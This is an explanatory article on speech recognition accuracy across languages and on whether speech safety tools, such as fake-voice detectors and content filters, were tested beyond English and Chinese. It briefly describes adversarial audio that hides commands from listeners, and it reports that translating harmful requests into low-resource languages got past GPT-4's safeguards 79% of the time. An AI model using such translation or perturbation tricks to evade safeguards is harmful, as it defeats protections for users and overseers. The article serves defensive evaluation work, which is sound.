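# Speech recognition across languages, and whether speech safety tools tested on English and Chinese work in low-resource languages

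## Speech recognition, its error rates and the safety tools that use speech

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Dictation, video captions and voice assistants rely on it. The first systems, in the 1950s, could recognize little more than spoken digits. Current systems come close to human accuracy in a few languages with plenty of training data, but Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues point out in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) that most of the world's 7,000 or more languages still have no support.

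Other speech programs are safety tools that detect cloned voices, resist recordings altered to fool a machine, or flag threats and abuse. Researchers have tested many of these tools only on English, Chinese or both. Some of the tools work only from a transcript, so their performance in other languages depends partly on how accurately those languages are transcribed.

### From sound to text

A modern recogniser usually has two parts. A speech encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a decoder turns those vectors into characters or words. For example, Omnilingual ASR, a family of open models for more than 1,600 languages that Meta released in November 2025, comes with two decoders for the same encoder.

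The encoder computes one vector every 20 milliseconds, each covering a 25-millisecond slice of sound. A Transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for an indistinct vowel also carries information about the sounds around it. Training needs no transcripts. The software hides stretches of the sequence, and the network has to pick the true content of each hidden slice from a set that also includes 100 wrong candidates from the same recording. Meta trained its largest encoder this way on 4.3 million hours of speech. Developers also build fake-voice detectors on pretrained speech encoders like these.

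Training the decoder requires transcripts. Omnilingual ASR has two decoders. The simpler one is a single layer that scores every character in its inventory for each slice of sound. It uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), so nobody has to mark where in the recording each letter falls. The other works like a language model, producing the transcript one character at a time based on the sound and the characters before it. Both output characters, while some other recognisers output whole words or pieces of words.

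A multilingual recogniser also has to determine which language it is transcribing. The user can supply the language, or the model can infer it from the sound. The model sometimes gets this wrong, because closely related languages are easy to confuse and some languages, such as Urdu, have more than one script. If it picks the wrong script, every character comes from the wrong alphabet, which ruins the whole transcript. Keren and colleagues therefore let the user of the language-model version pass in an optional code for language and script. When they trained a model with the code on every example and then withheld it, the error rate on one test set, Mozilla's Common Voice volunteer recordings, rose from 6.9% to 45.1%. They chose to supply the code for half of the training examples, which produced a model that works with or without it.

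### Counting the mistakes

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one, the reference, using as few edits as possible. It then counts substitutions (S, a wrong word), deletions (D, a missing word) and insertions (I, an extra word), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

For a test set, the program adds up the errors over all recordings and divides the total by the number of reference words. The WER can go above 100% because extra words count as errors, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) notes. If the speaker says "yes" and the recogniser writes "yes yes yes", the WER is 200%.

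The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation using characters instead of words. A German example from Keren and colleagues shows how far the two rates can differ. They had kept German out of the training data, and both the CTC version and the language-model version misspelt the sentence. The reference, "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), has 4 words and 22 characters, including spaces. The error rates below come from applying the formulas to the printed transcripts.

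| Model | Transcript | Wrong words | WER | Character edits | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | vas comt als nekstes | 3 | 75% | 6 | 27% |
| Language-model decoder | vas komt als nekstes | 3 | 75% | 5 | 23% |

The six edits in the CTC row are one in the first word (w to v), two in the second (k to c, and a lost m) and three in the last (ä to e, c to k, and a lost h). A German speaker could read that transcript aloud and be understood. WER still counts each misspelt word as a full error, so it stays the same when "comt" improves slightly to "komt".

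The reverse mistake is to treat a low CER as a low WER. Keren and colleagues use a CER of 10% as their threshold for acceptable quality. If errors fell on letters at random, that rate would put an error in about four in ten five-letter words. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of wrong words is usually smaller, but the two percentages are on different scales and should not be compared with each other.

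The measure that suits a language depends partly on how it is written. Thai and Chinese do not separate words with spaces, so researchers use CER for them, as *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) explains. Writers of Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, three languages of Kenya, use spaces inconsistently. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) adds a version of CER with all spaces removed, so that a disagreement about where a word ends is not counted as a failure to recognise the sound. Habit also affects which measure researchers report. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (Imam, Belay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies and found that most reported WER and very few reported CER, although many African languages express in one long word what English expresses in several.

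Both rates also depend on text normalisation, which standardises capitals, punctuation and script before errors are counted. Without it, a missing comma can count as an error. Two published rates are comparable only if both teams normalised their text in the same way.

### Scoring a detector

Fake-voice detectors need a different measure because they produce a decision rather than text. A detector gives each recording a score, and its operator chooses a threshold. If a higher score means "more likely human", the detector accepts every recording above the threshold as human. For example, five human recordings might score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and five synthetic ones 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

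| Threshold | Human recordings rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 6.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A bank worried about fraud might prefer a threshold of 6.5, and a phone company that doesn't want to turn away real customers might prefer 2.5. The equal error rate (EER) avoids that choice by reporting the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally frequent, here 20%. An EER of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing. On a real test set the two rates may never match exactly, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) takes the threshold where they are closest and averages them.

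Finding the threshold for an EER requires knowing which test recordings are fake, but the operator of a deployed detector does not know which incoming recordings are fake. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) describe a case where the EER on new recordings was 11.2%, but the threshold fixed beforehand rejected 78.7% of genuine speech. An EER is therefore best read as a measure of how well the scores separate human from synthetic speech, not as the error rate that users will meet.

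Some competitions use macro-F1 instead, including the AT-ADD challenge in detecting synthetic audio, which Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *AT-ADD*. For fakes, precision is the share of recordings labelled fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector labels as fake. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for fakes and the F1 for human speech, and higher is better. Teams in AT-ADD had to submit plain real-or-fake decisions and could tune their thresholds only on the released training and development data. A badly placed threshold therefore lowers a team's score, so the score reflects working conditions somewhat better than an EER does.

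### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little data for building language technology, but they disagree on how little and on what to count. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers on such languages and found definitions based on money and political standing, the number of speakers and trained experts, existing data and software, and how much say the community has in what gets built. A shortage of labelled data was the most common criterion. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Quechua, the Indigenous language of the Andes, has millions of speakers and still counts as low-resource. Some papers also use the term for experiments that discard most of a large language's data. English still has a standard spelling and plenty of text after nine-tenths of its recordings are deleted, so results from such experiments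 may not carry over to a language that lacks both.

Numerical cut-offs differ just as much.

| Work | What it counts | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keren and colleagues | Hours of transcribed speech for training | under 10 | 10–50 | over 50 |
| Xie and colleagues | Clips in the training and development sets | under 100 | 100–999 | 1,000 or more |

If each clip lasted five seconds, 100 clips would come to a little over eight minutes. More importantly, the two papers count different data. *Omnilingual ASR* counts the hours in Meta's combined training set, which includes internal and licensed recordings, so an outside team may have far less for the same language. *AT-ADD* counts the clips in one challenge's data, so a language with hundreds of hours of transcribed speech elsewhere would still be low-resource there if the organisers had included only 50 clips of it.

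Some evidence supports the 10-hour line. *Oral to Web* (2026), which presents recordings in 40 languages of Bangladesh, cites a 2019 finding by Adams and colleagues that recognition gets sharply worse below 10 hours of labelled data. Every language in that collection has less than that, between 64 and 352 minutes. In the review by Imam and colleagues, 18 of the 57 African datasets with a stated size held less than 10 hours. But recognition is still possible with less data. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), which covers Manx and Cornish, reports a WER below 50% from 40 minutes of short recordings. Whether a transcript with nearly half its words wrong is useful depends on the person or system that reads it.

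### Three families of safety tool

A fake-voice detector classifies a recording as human or synthetic speech. A common design puts a small classifier on top of a pretrained speech encoder and trains both on recordings labelled real or fake. The label depends on how the voice was produced, not on the recording's quality. Xie and colleagues label a human voice "real" even after compression or a change of speed, and a synthetic voice "fake" even after it is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

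Other defences protect against adversarial audio, in which an attacker adds a faint, carefully computed disturbance to a recording so that a person hears an ordinary sentence but the recogniser transcribes something else, perhaps a command. These defences include cleaning the sound before recognition, training the recogniser on disturbed recordings, and checking for signs of tampering. Attackers can use the same kind of disturbance against fake-voice detectors.

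Platforms use content filters to check voice chat and uploaded audio for abuse, threats or other harmful material. In voice assistants, the filter is often a guard model, a classifier that labels a user's request or the assistant's reply as safe or unsafe.

### Transcript or sound

Content filters for speech come in two designs. A cascaded filter runs a recogniser and passes the transcript to a text classifier, while an end-to-end filter classifies the sound itself. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) recommends classifying sound directly, partly because a compact audio classifier avoids the heavy computation of a recogniser. *Seamless* (2023), on Meta's speech translation models, gives the most important reason for languages with poor recognition, which is that a filter without a recogniser does not depend on a component whose quality varies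 between languages. An end-to-end filter may also catch hostility in tone of voice, which a transcript loses. *Beyond Content* (2026) likewise criticises conventional detection of toxic speech for often ignoring everything but the words.

A cascaded filter inherits every recognition error. In the German example above, a filter searching for the word "nächstes" would not find it in either transcript. A classifier trained on varied spelling might still recognise "nekstes", but no text classifier can recover a threat that the recogniser left out or wrote in the wrong script. The recogniser's error rate is therefore part of the evidence about how well the filter works, although WER is only a rough measure of the damage because it counts a lost "the" the same as a lost "kill".

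Tools that work on sound avoid that problem, but they still depend on language because their encoders and classifiers were trained on particular languages. *MuTox* (2024) provides human labels of toxic speech in 30 languages and a classifier meant for more than 100, so for most of those languages the classifier must rely on what it learned from others. According to *Seamless*, that classifier also takes its input from a different encoder for each language.

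The division also does not follow the three families exactly. Fake-voice detectors normally work on sound, but the runner-up in the AT-ADD track for mixed audio used its model for difficult speech only when Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, returned a transcription. Some defences against adversarial audio compare transcripts, while others work only on the sound. It is safer to check whether each tool uses a recogniser at any stage.

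Results obtained in English and Chinese may not hold in Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, in Nyishi, spoken in the hills of north-east India, or in Quechua. Some of these languages have more data than others. Imam and colleagues mention a project to build 500-hour collections for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which would take Hausa well past the 10-hour line. But a recogniser that works in Hausa is little evidence that a fake-voice detector trained without Hausa will work there too. Trusting a cascaded filter in Hausa would require knowing how often the recogniser errs on Hausa speech and how well the text classifier handles Hausa text containing those errors. Trusting the detector would require testing it on human and synthetic Hausa recordings, at a threshold fixed before anyone looked at the answers.

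## Which languages speech safety research has tested

Most datasets for training and testing fake-voice detectors are in English or Chinese. Research on the safety of language models is also skewed towards English, although nearly all of it concerns text.

### Datasets of fake speech

*SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares its 46-language dataset with 18 earlier datasets of fake speech. The table below groups the earlier datasets by language.

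| Languages | Number | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 9 | ASVspoof 2015, 2019 LA, 2021 LA, 2021 DF and 5; FakeOrReal; In-the-Wild; DFADD; SpoofCeleb |
| Chinese only | 4 | ADD 2022, ADD 2023, CFAD, CD-ADD |
| English and Chinese | 1 | VoiceWukong |
| Other combinations | 4 | WaveFake (English, Japanese), HABLA (Spanish), CVoiceFake (5 languages), MLAAD (23 languages) |

Fourteen of the 18 datasets contain only English, Chinese or both. Huang and colleagues list CD-ADD as Chinese in their table but call it English in their text, though it belongs to the 14 either way. The 14 hold about 82% of the 8.2 million clips in the list, while MLAAD, which covers the most languages, holds 1%.

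*Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 datasets and found 25 with one language, six with two and eight with more. It gives the number of languages in each dataset without naming them, but describes the speech as mostly English or Chinese. Only one of the 24 datasets dated 2023 or earlier covers more than two languages, compared with seven of the 15 dated 2024 or 2025. MLAAD has grown to 51 languages. Neither list is complete. This audit's list omits HABLA, for instance, and both lists omit IndicSynth, which covers 12 low-resource Indian languages according to *XMAD-Bench* (2025).

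Most competitions have also covered few languages. Xie and colleagues compared their AT-ADD challenge with eight other challenge datasets and found a stated number of languages for six. Four have one language, one has two, and one, RADAR, has four. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) lists these four as English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with separate categories for Singapore English and Taiwanese Mandarin. English and Mandarin, including those varieties, make up 69% of the recordings. AT-ADD has 96 languages in its speech track, but half of the human recordings in the training set come from two English corpora, LibriTTS-R and LJSpeech.

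Researchers do not always use every language in a multilingual dataset. The experiments in *CoReLoop* (2026), a paper on a new detector, use only the English and Chinese recordings from SpeechFake. They also use a version of MLAAD with synthetic speech in 40 languages, but the accompanying human recordings cover only eight of them. Hindi is among the 32 languages with synthetic speech but no human speech. A detector trained on such data could learn to treat Hindi itself as a sign of fakery, and researchers could not use the same data to measure how often it mistakes real Hindi speech for fake.

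### Languages in work on adversarial audio

No comparable audit of adversarial audio is at hand, so the two papers below are only examples and cannot show how often researchers use each language. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on speech recognisers and defences against those attacks. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is about attacks on language models that accept speech.

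| Work | Datasets | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | LibriSpeech | English |
| | AISHELL-1 | Mandarin Chinese |
| Ma and colleagues | LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM3, MGB3, Artie bias corpus | English |
| | FLEURS | English, French, German, Japanese, Chinese |

All five languages have plenty of transcribed speech. FLEURS covers many more languages, including some with little transcribed speech, so a shortage of test recordings does not explain the choice of these five. Of the 18 datasets that Huang and colleagues list, only ASVspoof 5, which is in English, includes attacks on fake-voice detectors.

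### Reviews of language-model safety

Researchers have reviewed the literature on language-model safety far more thoroughly than the literature on speech safety. Language-model safety research includes tests of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests and whether filters recognise abuse. The reviews are relevant to speech because cascaded filters transcribe speech and then run a text classifier, which developers may have built for English.

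In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They found that researchers studied English far more than other languages, and that the gap was growing. English was studied about ten times as often as Chinese, and about half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The search selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it would have missed a paper on hate speech that used neither word.

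*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies whose datasets cover 111 languages. Coverage is very uneven. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. The review also sorts languages into six classes by how much digital text and technology they have. Almost 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the richest class, and under 8% include any from the poorest.

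*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. Each study had to date from after January 2020, be written in English, report empirical results and focus mainly on language-model safety. It also had to cover at least one language other than English or propose a method that could apply to such languages. The reviewers excluded studies that dealt only with English.

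English is still the main language in the 50 studies, whether they concern benchmarks, training methods or attacks. Many low-resource languages appear, with little work on each. The number of studies that tested a low-resource language may be well below 50, because a study could meet the language rule by testing French, which is not low-resource. The search terms included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so studies of those four were easier to find than studies of languages left out of the search terms, such as Quechua.

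In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed non-English benchmarks, plus two English ones for comparison, to measure how many focus on low-resource languages. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks do, compared with nine of the ten benchmarks for general ability. The reviewers picked those ten partly as examples of good method, so the contrast is probably exaggerated, but the nine show that people can collect test material in these languages. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa hardly appear in the safety benchmarks.

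Mustafa and Wu found that 34 of their 37 benchmarks use text alone. Only *MuTox* and BharatBench, a set of tests for Indian languages, include speech. BharatBench measures general ability rather than safety, which leaves *MuTox* as the only speech safety benchmark in the collection. The other reviews also deal mainly with text, so their figures cannot be used to count speech research.

### Why English and Chinese

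People who build a fake-speech dataset start with recordings of human speech, which usually also supply the sentences and voices for the fakes. In English and Chinese, they can download suitable recordings for free. Staněk and colleagues traced the human speech in their 39 datasets and kept finding the same sources: LJSpeech and VCTK in English, AISHELL in Chinese, and several corpora made from LibriVox, a library of audiobooks read by volunteers. Four of the datasets each list 107 speakers, 46 men and 61 women, which suggests that all four use the same people. The datasets are therefore less varied than their number implies, even within English.

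Free recordings exist in other languages, and Huang and colleagues took the human speech for the 46-language part of SpeechFake from Common Voice. Fake speech was harder to obtain, because most speech synthesis tools mainly support English or Chinese. The English and Chinese part of SpeechFake contains output from 40 tools, but the 46-language part contains output from only six, of which EdgeTTS supports the most languages. *RADAR Challenge 2026* reports the same difficulty with only six language varieties, because some of its synthesis systems could not produce all of them.

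The shortage of speech synthesis tools also makes tests less informative. If only one tool can generate speech in a language, the test measures how well a detector recognises that tool's output, and the detector might miss fakes made with a newer tool. Attackers face the same shortage, which probably makes convincing fakes rarer in small languages for now. But they do not always need text-to-speech software for the language. Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording and keeps the words, so an attacker who speaks Hausa, or can hire someone who does, could record the words and then change the voice.

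Adversarial audio attacks are easiest to measure on a recogniser that makes few mistakes without them. If the recogniser already gets half the words wrong, fewer correct words remain for an attack to change, and its effects are harder to separate from ordinary errors. Researchers also need a model that handles the language they want to test. Granite-Speech, one of the two models that Ma and colleagues attacked, was designed to recognise English only.

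Researchers keep testing on the same languages because they want to compare their results with earlier ones. Two detectors' error rates are comparable only if both teams used the same test recordings, and the older results come from recordings in English and Chinese. Even Huang and colleagues, who had their own data in 46 languages, also tested their detectors on seven outside datasets, six of which contain only English or only Chinese. The seventh, WaveFake, also includes Japanese. A team that tested a detector only on Hausa would have few published figures to compare with its own, and might have to rerun the older detectors itself.

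Funding and organisation also affect which languages are tested. Mustafa and Wu found the most safety tests written by native speakers in languages with institutional investment, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali. Similar support may have helped produce datasets of Chinese fake speech, since two of the four Chinese-only datasets came from one competition series, the Audio Deepfake Detection Challenge.

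Reviewers may add to the pressure by expecting results on familiar English benchmarks and treating work on a small language as niche. The evidence for this is thin, and Yong and colleagues mostly speculate about it. Free corpora and the limits of synthesis tools are much better documented causes.

### Untested languages

These counts show which languages lack published tests, but not whether the tools fail in those languages, and the few available results are mixed. In a 2023 text experiment cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. In speech, Huang and colleagues trained a detector only on English and Chinese and measured error rates below 1% in Hindi, Persian and several other languages, though the synthetic speech in those tests came from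 tools also represented in the training data.

The counts can also make the gap look wider than it is, because companies may test their products in languages that no published paper covers. A buyer in Nigeria could ask a detector's vendor for its results on Hausa. If the vendor has none, published papers will rarely have any either.

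## How recognition accuracy varies across languages

Researchers have tested speech recognition in far more languages than they have tested safety tools. Meta's largest Omnilingual ASR model gets about 3% of characters wrong on average in languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech, and 18% in languages with under 10 hours. Some other well-known models get more than 70% of characters wrong in many African languages, and sometimes produce whole transcripts in the wrong language.

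### Training hours and error

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on about 680,000 hours of speech, more than 430,000 of them in English. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, Radford and colleagues compared the training hours in each language with the WER in that language. They estimated that WER halves with every 16-fold increase in hours. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the relation is:

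WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

If a language has 100 hours of training data and a WER of 40%, the relation predicts 20% at 1,600 hours and 10% at 25,600 hours. Each halving takes 16 times as much new data as the one before.

*Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) lists Whisper's training hours for 20 languages. Finnish had 1,066 hours and Lithuanian 67, a ratio of about 16, so the relation predicts twice the WER in Lithuanian. German had 13,344 hours and Basque 21, so it predicts a WER about five times as high in Basque. Liang and colleagues tested Whisper on roughly ten minutes of speech per language, and WER tended to fall as training hours rose. But they excluded languages with a WER above 60% and languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, so their sample is missing many of Whisper's worst results.

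Whisper is less accurate in some languages than expected from their hours of training data. Radford and colleagues named Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean among the largest exceptions. They suggested that these languages gain little from the mostly Indo-European training data, that Whisper's set of word pieces suits them badly, or that their data is of lower quality. In early trials by Liang and colleagues, Whisper often misidentified Danish, Uzbek and Swahili or used non-standard spelling, even though Danish has more training data than the other two.

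The relation compares different languages within one model. It does not measure what happens when a team adds hours to a single language.

### Omnilingual ASR in more than 1,600 languages

Keren and colleagues grouped Omnilingual ASR's languages by the amount of transcribed speech Meta had for training. The table shows how many languages in each group had a CER below 10% with the largest model and the language-model decoder.

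| Transcribed training speech | Languages | CER below 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10–50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Under 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

The mean CER was 3.1% in the group with over 50 hours and 18.0% in the group with under 10.

Languages with 10 to 50 hours reached the 10% mark as often as languages with more, so the dividing line seems to be 10 hours. But the groups also differ in the type of recordings they contain. Many of the languages come from MMS-lab, a collection of high-quality recordings with only a handful of speakers per language. For about 350 other languages, Meta commissioned spontaneous speech and aimed for 10 hours each, so many of them fall in or near the lowest group. A CTC model with the largest encoder had a CER of 3.1% on MMS-lab and 20.8% on the commissioned recordings. Some of the gap between the groups is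 therefore probably due to the difference between clean recordings and ordinary talk. Background noise alone explains little of it, because errors rose sharply only in the noisiest 1% of recordings.

Keren and colleagues sorted 1,570 languages into 14 groups by ancestry and similarity, and 1,237 of the languages (79%) had a character error rate (CER) of 10% or less. Afroasiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, had the highest average CER at 11.8%. Indo-European languages averaged 9.1%, although they include most of the languages with the largest datasets. A group of 83 languages from the Amazon basin averaged only 2.0%. Clean test recordings from few speakers are a more plausible explanation for this low average than the Amazonian languages being four times easier to transcribe.

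Accuracy can also differ widely between languages with the same amount of training data. Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria, each had 7.6 hours of training speech. The largest model's CER was 5.6% in Dhivehi and 38.9% in Eloyi. Puno Quechua, with 9.9 hours, had a CER of 1.3%.

Further training on a single language can help a lot. Keren and colleagues tested this on 11 languages with 5 to 10 hours of training data each. In Igo, a language of Togo, about an hour of training on 32 graphics processors cut the character error rate of their smallest CTC model, which has about 300 million parameters, from 44.3% to 18.8%. The largest general model had an error rate of 24.3%.

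#### Compared with Whisper

Keren and colleagues also measured the average CER of Whisper large-v3, a later version trained on about 5 million hours, on the languages it officially supports.

| Test set | Languages | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual ASR, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS (audiobooks) | 8 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| FLEURS | 81 | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Common Voice | 76 | 55.6% | 6.4% |

Whisper was slightly more accurate than Omnilingual ASR in the eight well-resourced audiobook languages and far less accurate on the broader sets. The averages exaggerate how often a user would notice the difference, because many poorly supported languages raise Whisper's average CER. Omnilingual ASR had the lower CER in 65 of the 81 FLEURS languages, and in 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken. It also had the advantages of being trained on other recordings from all three collections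 and receiving the correct language code in these tests.

The improvement over other massively multilingual models is much smaller. Omnilingual ASR had an average CER of 6.2% on all 102 FLEURS languages, compared with 6.3% for MMS, Meta's earlier model for about 1,100 languages, and 6.5% for the best version of Google's Universal Speech Model. Omnilingual ASR's main advance is the number of languages it adds.

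#### Languages left out of training

One version of Omnilingual ASR can transcribe a language even if its training data included no transcribed speech in that language. The user provides a few recordings with their transcripts, which the decoder processes before transcribing a new recording. Meta trained the model for this by giving it several such examples in one language and having it transcribe another recording in the same language.

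To test the method, Keren and colleagues removed 32 languages from the transcribed training data, half with plenty of data and half with little.

| Decoder | Examples supplied | CER in the 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0 | 26.3% |
| Language model | 0 | 31.0% |
| Language model | 5 | 17.6% |
| Language model | 10 | 14.4% |

Keren and colleagues report the improvement as a fall from 26.3% to 14.4%, but those two figures come from different decoders. When both use the language-model decoder, the fall is from 31.0% to 14.4%. Meta had also pretrained the encoder on untranscribed speech in more than 1,600 languages, probably including many of the 32, so they were not entirely new to the system.

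In a second experiment with 32 other languages, examples close in meaning to the test sentence lowered the error rate on MMS-lab to 15.9%, from 17.9% with examples picked at random. Keren and colleagues also supplied the test recording itself, with its correct transcript, as all five examples. The error rate was still 11.6%, so the decoder doesn't simply copy text that the user has given it. With this method and ten examples, CER on MMS-lab rose from 2.9% to 4.3% in languages that the model already covers, so Meta released this version separately.

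### Tests by other teams

In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 open models on 39 African languages. They combined six public collections into a test set of 199,438 recordings. They removed punctuation and capitals before scoring, and ranked the models by their median character error rate (CER) across languages.

| Model | Median CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR (9 versions) | 9–16% | 32–54% |
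| MMS (2 versions) | 16–20% | 52% |
| data2vec-audio-large (English only) | 50% | 104% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 74% | 97% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 81% | 98% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 88% | 124% |

Every model outside the Omnilingual ASR and MMS families had a median character error rate (CER) of 46% or more. Even the best model got about a third of the words wrong.

A CER of 50% means little. The English-only model got half the characters right in languages absent from its training data, but hardly any whole words. Muchai and colleagues attribute such scores to overlap with English words. Approximate spelling probably helps too, since a model that writes roughly the right sounds in Latin letters will match many characters by chance or resemblance. Whisper had a higher CER than the English-only model, despite its multilingual training.

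PazaBench is only partly independent of Meta's training data. All six of its sources are also on the list of data Meta used for Omnilingual ASR. Most of them have separate test recordings, but Naija Voices, a collection of Nigerian speech, does not. Muchai and colleagues drew their own sample from it, which makes up 29% of the benchmark, and Meta may have trained on some of the same recordings. The researchers warn about such overlap and recommend reading the results as a ranking, not as a forecast of accuracy on new speech. The gap of about 30 points between the Omnilingual ASR family and most other models is probably too large for overlap to explain, but the 9% could be optimistic.

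Muchai and colleagues also compared languages by their median CER across all 52 models. Arabic had a median above 90%, although it has more training data than most of the other 38 languages. They conclude that a difficult script can matter more than the amount of data. One weakness of this comparison is that 19 of the models were trained only on English. A model that writes only Latin letters will get almost every Arabic or Amharic character wrong, however easy the language is. When Muchai and colleagues removed the English-only models, the differences between language families shrank only slightly.

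#### Indian languages and commercial services

*SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model for 65 Indian languages and dialects. The researchers compared it with another open model, IndicConformer, and with two commercial services: Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, and Saaras v3, a speech recogniser from the Indian company Sarvam AI. The table shows WERs for some of the languages.

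| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
| Nepali | 41.4% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 21.5% |
| Manipuri | 103.4% | 37.8% | 39.2% | 41.6% |
| Santali | 72.0% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Mizo | 39.2% | 97.1% | no output | 25.3% |
| Garo | 69.4% | 106.2% | no output | 9.5% |
| Nyishi | 90.7% | 96.3% | no output | 93.9% |

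In Hindi the four systems are within a percentage point of each other, so a buyer who tested only Hindi would have no reason to prefer one. But in Manipuri the two commercial services differ by more than 65 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy also varied greatly with the kind of speech. Its word error rate was 8.7% on Hindi sentences from FLEURS but averaged 53.2% on VAANI, a collection in which people across India describe pictures in their own words.

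None of the three rival systems is listed as supporting Mizo, Garo or Nyishi, so their results in these languages show how they perform outside their stated range. IndicConformer produced no text, so users could at least tell that something was wrong, whereas Saaras v3 produced text that was nearly all wrong.

SraVaani's WER ranges from 9.5% in Garo to 93.9% in Nyishi, although the Nyishi test used only about eight minutes of speech. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that Garo benefits from related languages with more data, while Nyishi has no such relative in the training set. The training set does include 100 to 1,000 hours of Bodo, a close relative of Garo. But Kokborok, which belongs to the same branch, had a WER of 68.2%. It had only 1 to 10 hours of training data, while Garo had 10 to 100, so a related language may not help much without a minimum amount of data in the language itself.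 Chakma and Nagamese also had 10 to 100 hours, but their WERs were about 50%, which leaves much of Garo's result unexplained. For most of the smaller languages, the training and test recordings come from the same collection, VAANI, so SraVaani may do worse on other speech.

### Architecture or coverage

Omnilingual ASR and MMS lead the African ranking and also cover by far the most languages. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* that a model's architecture matters more than the languages it covered beforehand. They gave three models 200 hours of further training in each of six languages: Swahili, Kikuyu, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali.

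| Model | Design | Languages supported beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | Speech encoder attached to a large language model | 8 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | Encoder and decoder | 99 |
| MMS | Encoder with CTC | 1,162 |

Phi-4 had the narrowest language coverage but the lowest character error rate (CER) in four of the six languages. MMS came second with similar results, and Whisper did badly. In Kikuyu, for example, Phi-4 had a CER of 21% and Whisper 71%.

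These results are weak evidence about architecture. Muchai and colleagues tested one model of each design, and the three models also differ in size, pretraining data, vocabulary and which parts the team trained. For MMS, they trained only small add-on modules called adapters. They acknowledge in their limitations that they compared particular models and did not show that architecture caused the differences.

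The amount of training also limits the conclusion. By Keren and colleagues' cut-off, a language with 200 hours of recordings is high-resource. Once a model has trained on that much Kikuyu, it may hardly matter whether it supported the language before. Prior support matters much more without that training. In PazaBench, the unmodified Phi-4 had a median CER of 85%, compared with 16% for the better version of MMS. A community with five hours of recordings is closer to having no training data than to having the amount used in the six-language study.

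The same experiment gives a rough check on the relation between training hours and error found for Whisper. If that relation held for further training, tripling the data from 150 to 450 hours would cut errors by about 24%. The average CER in the six languages fell by only about 3% of its starting value for MMS and 13% for Phi-4. However, four of the six languages had fewer than 450 hours of recordings, so some recordings must have been reused in training. Repeated recordings improve a model less than new ones, so the benefit of more new data could be larger. The comparison is also inexact because the Whisper relation is for WER, not CER.

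Comparisons within the Omnilingual ASR family come closer to isolating single causes, because Meta could change one part and keep most others the same.

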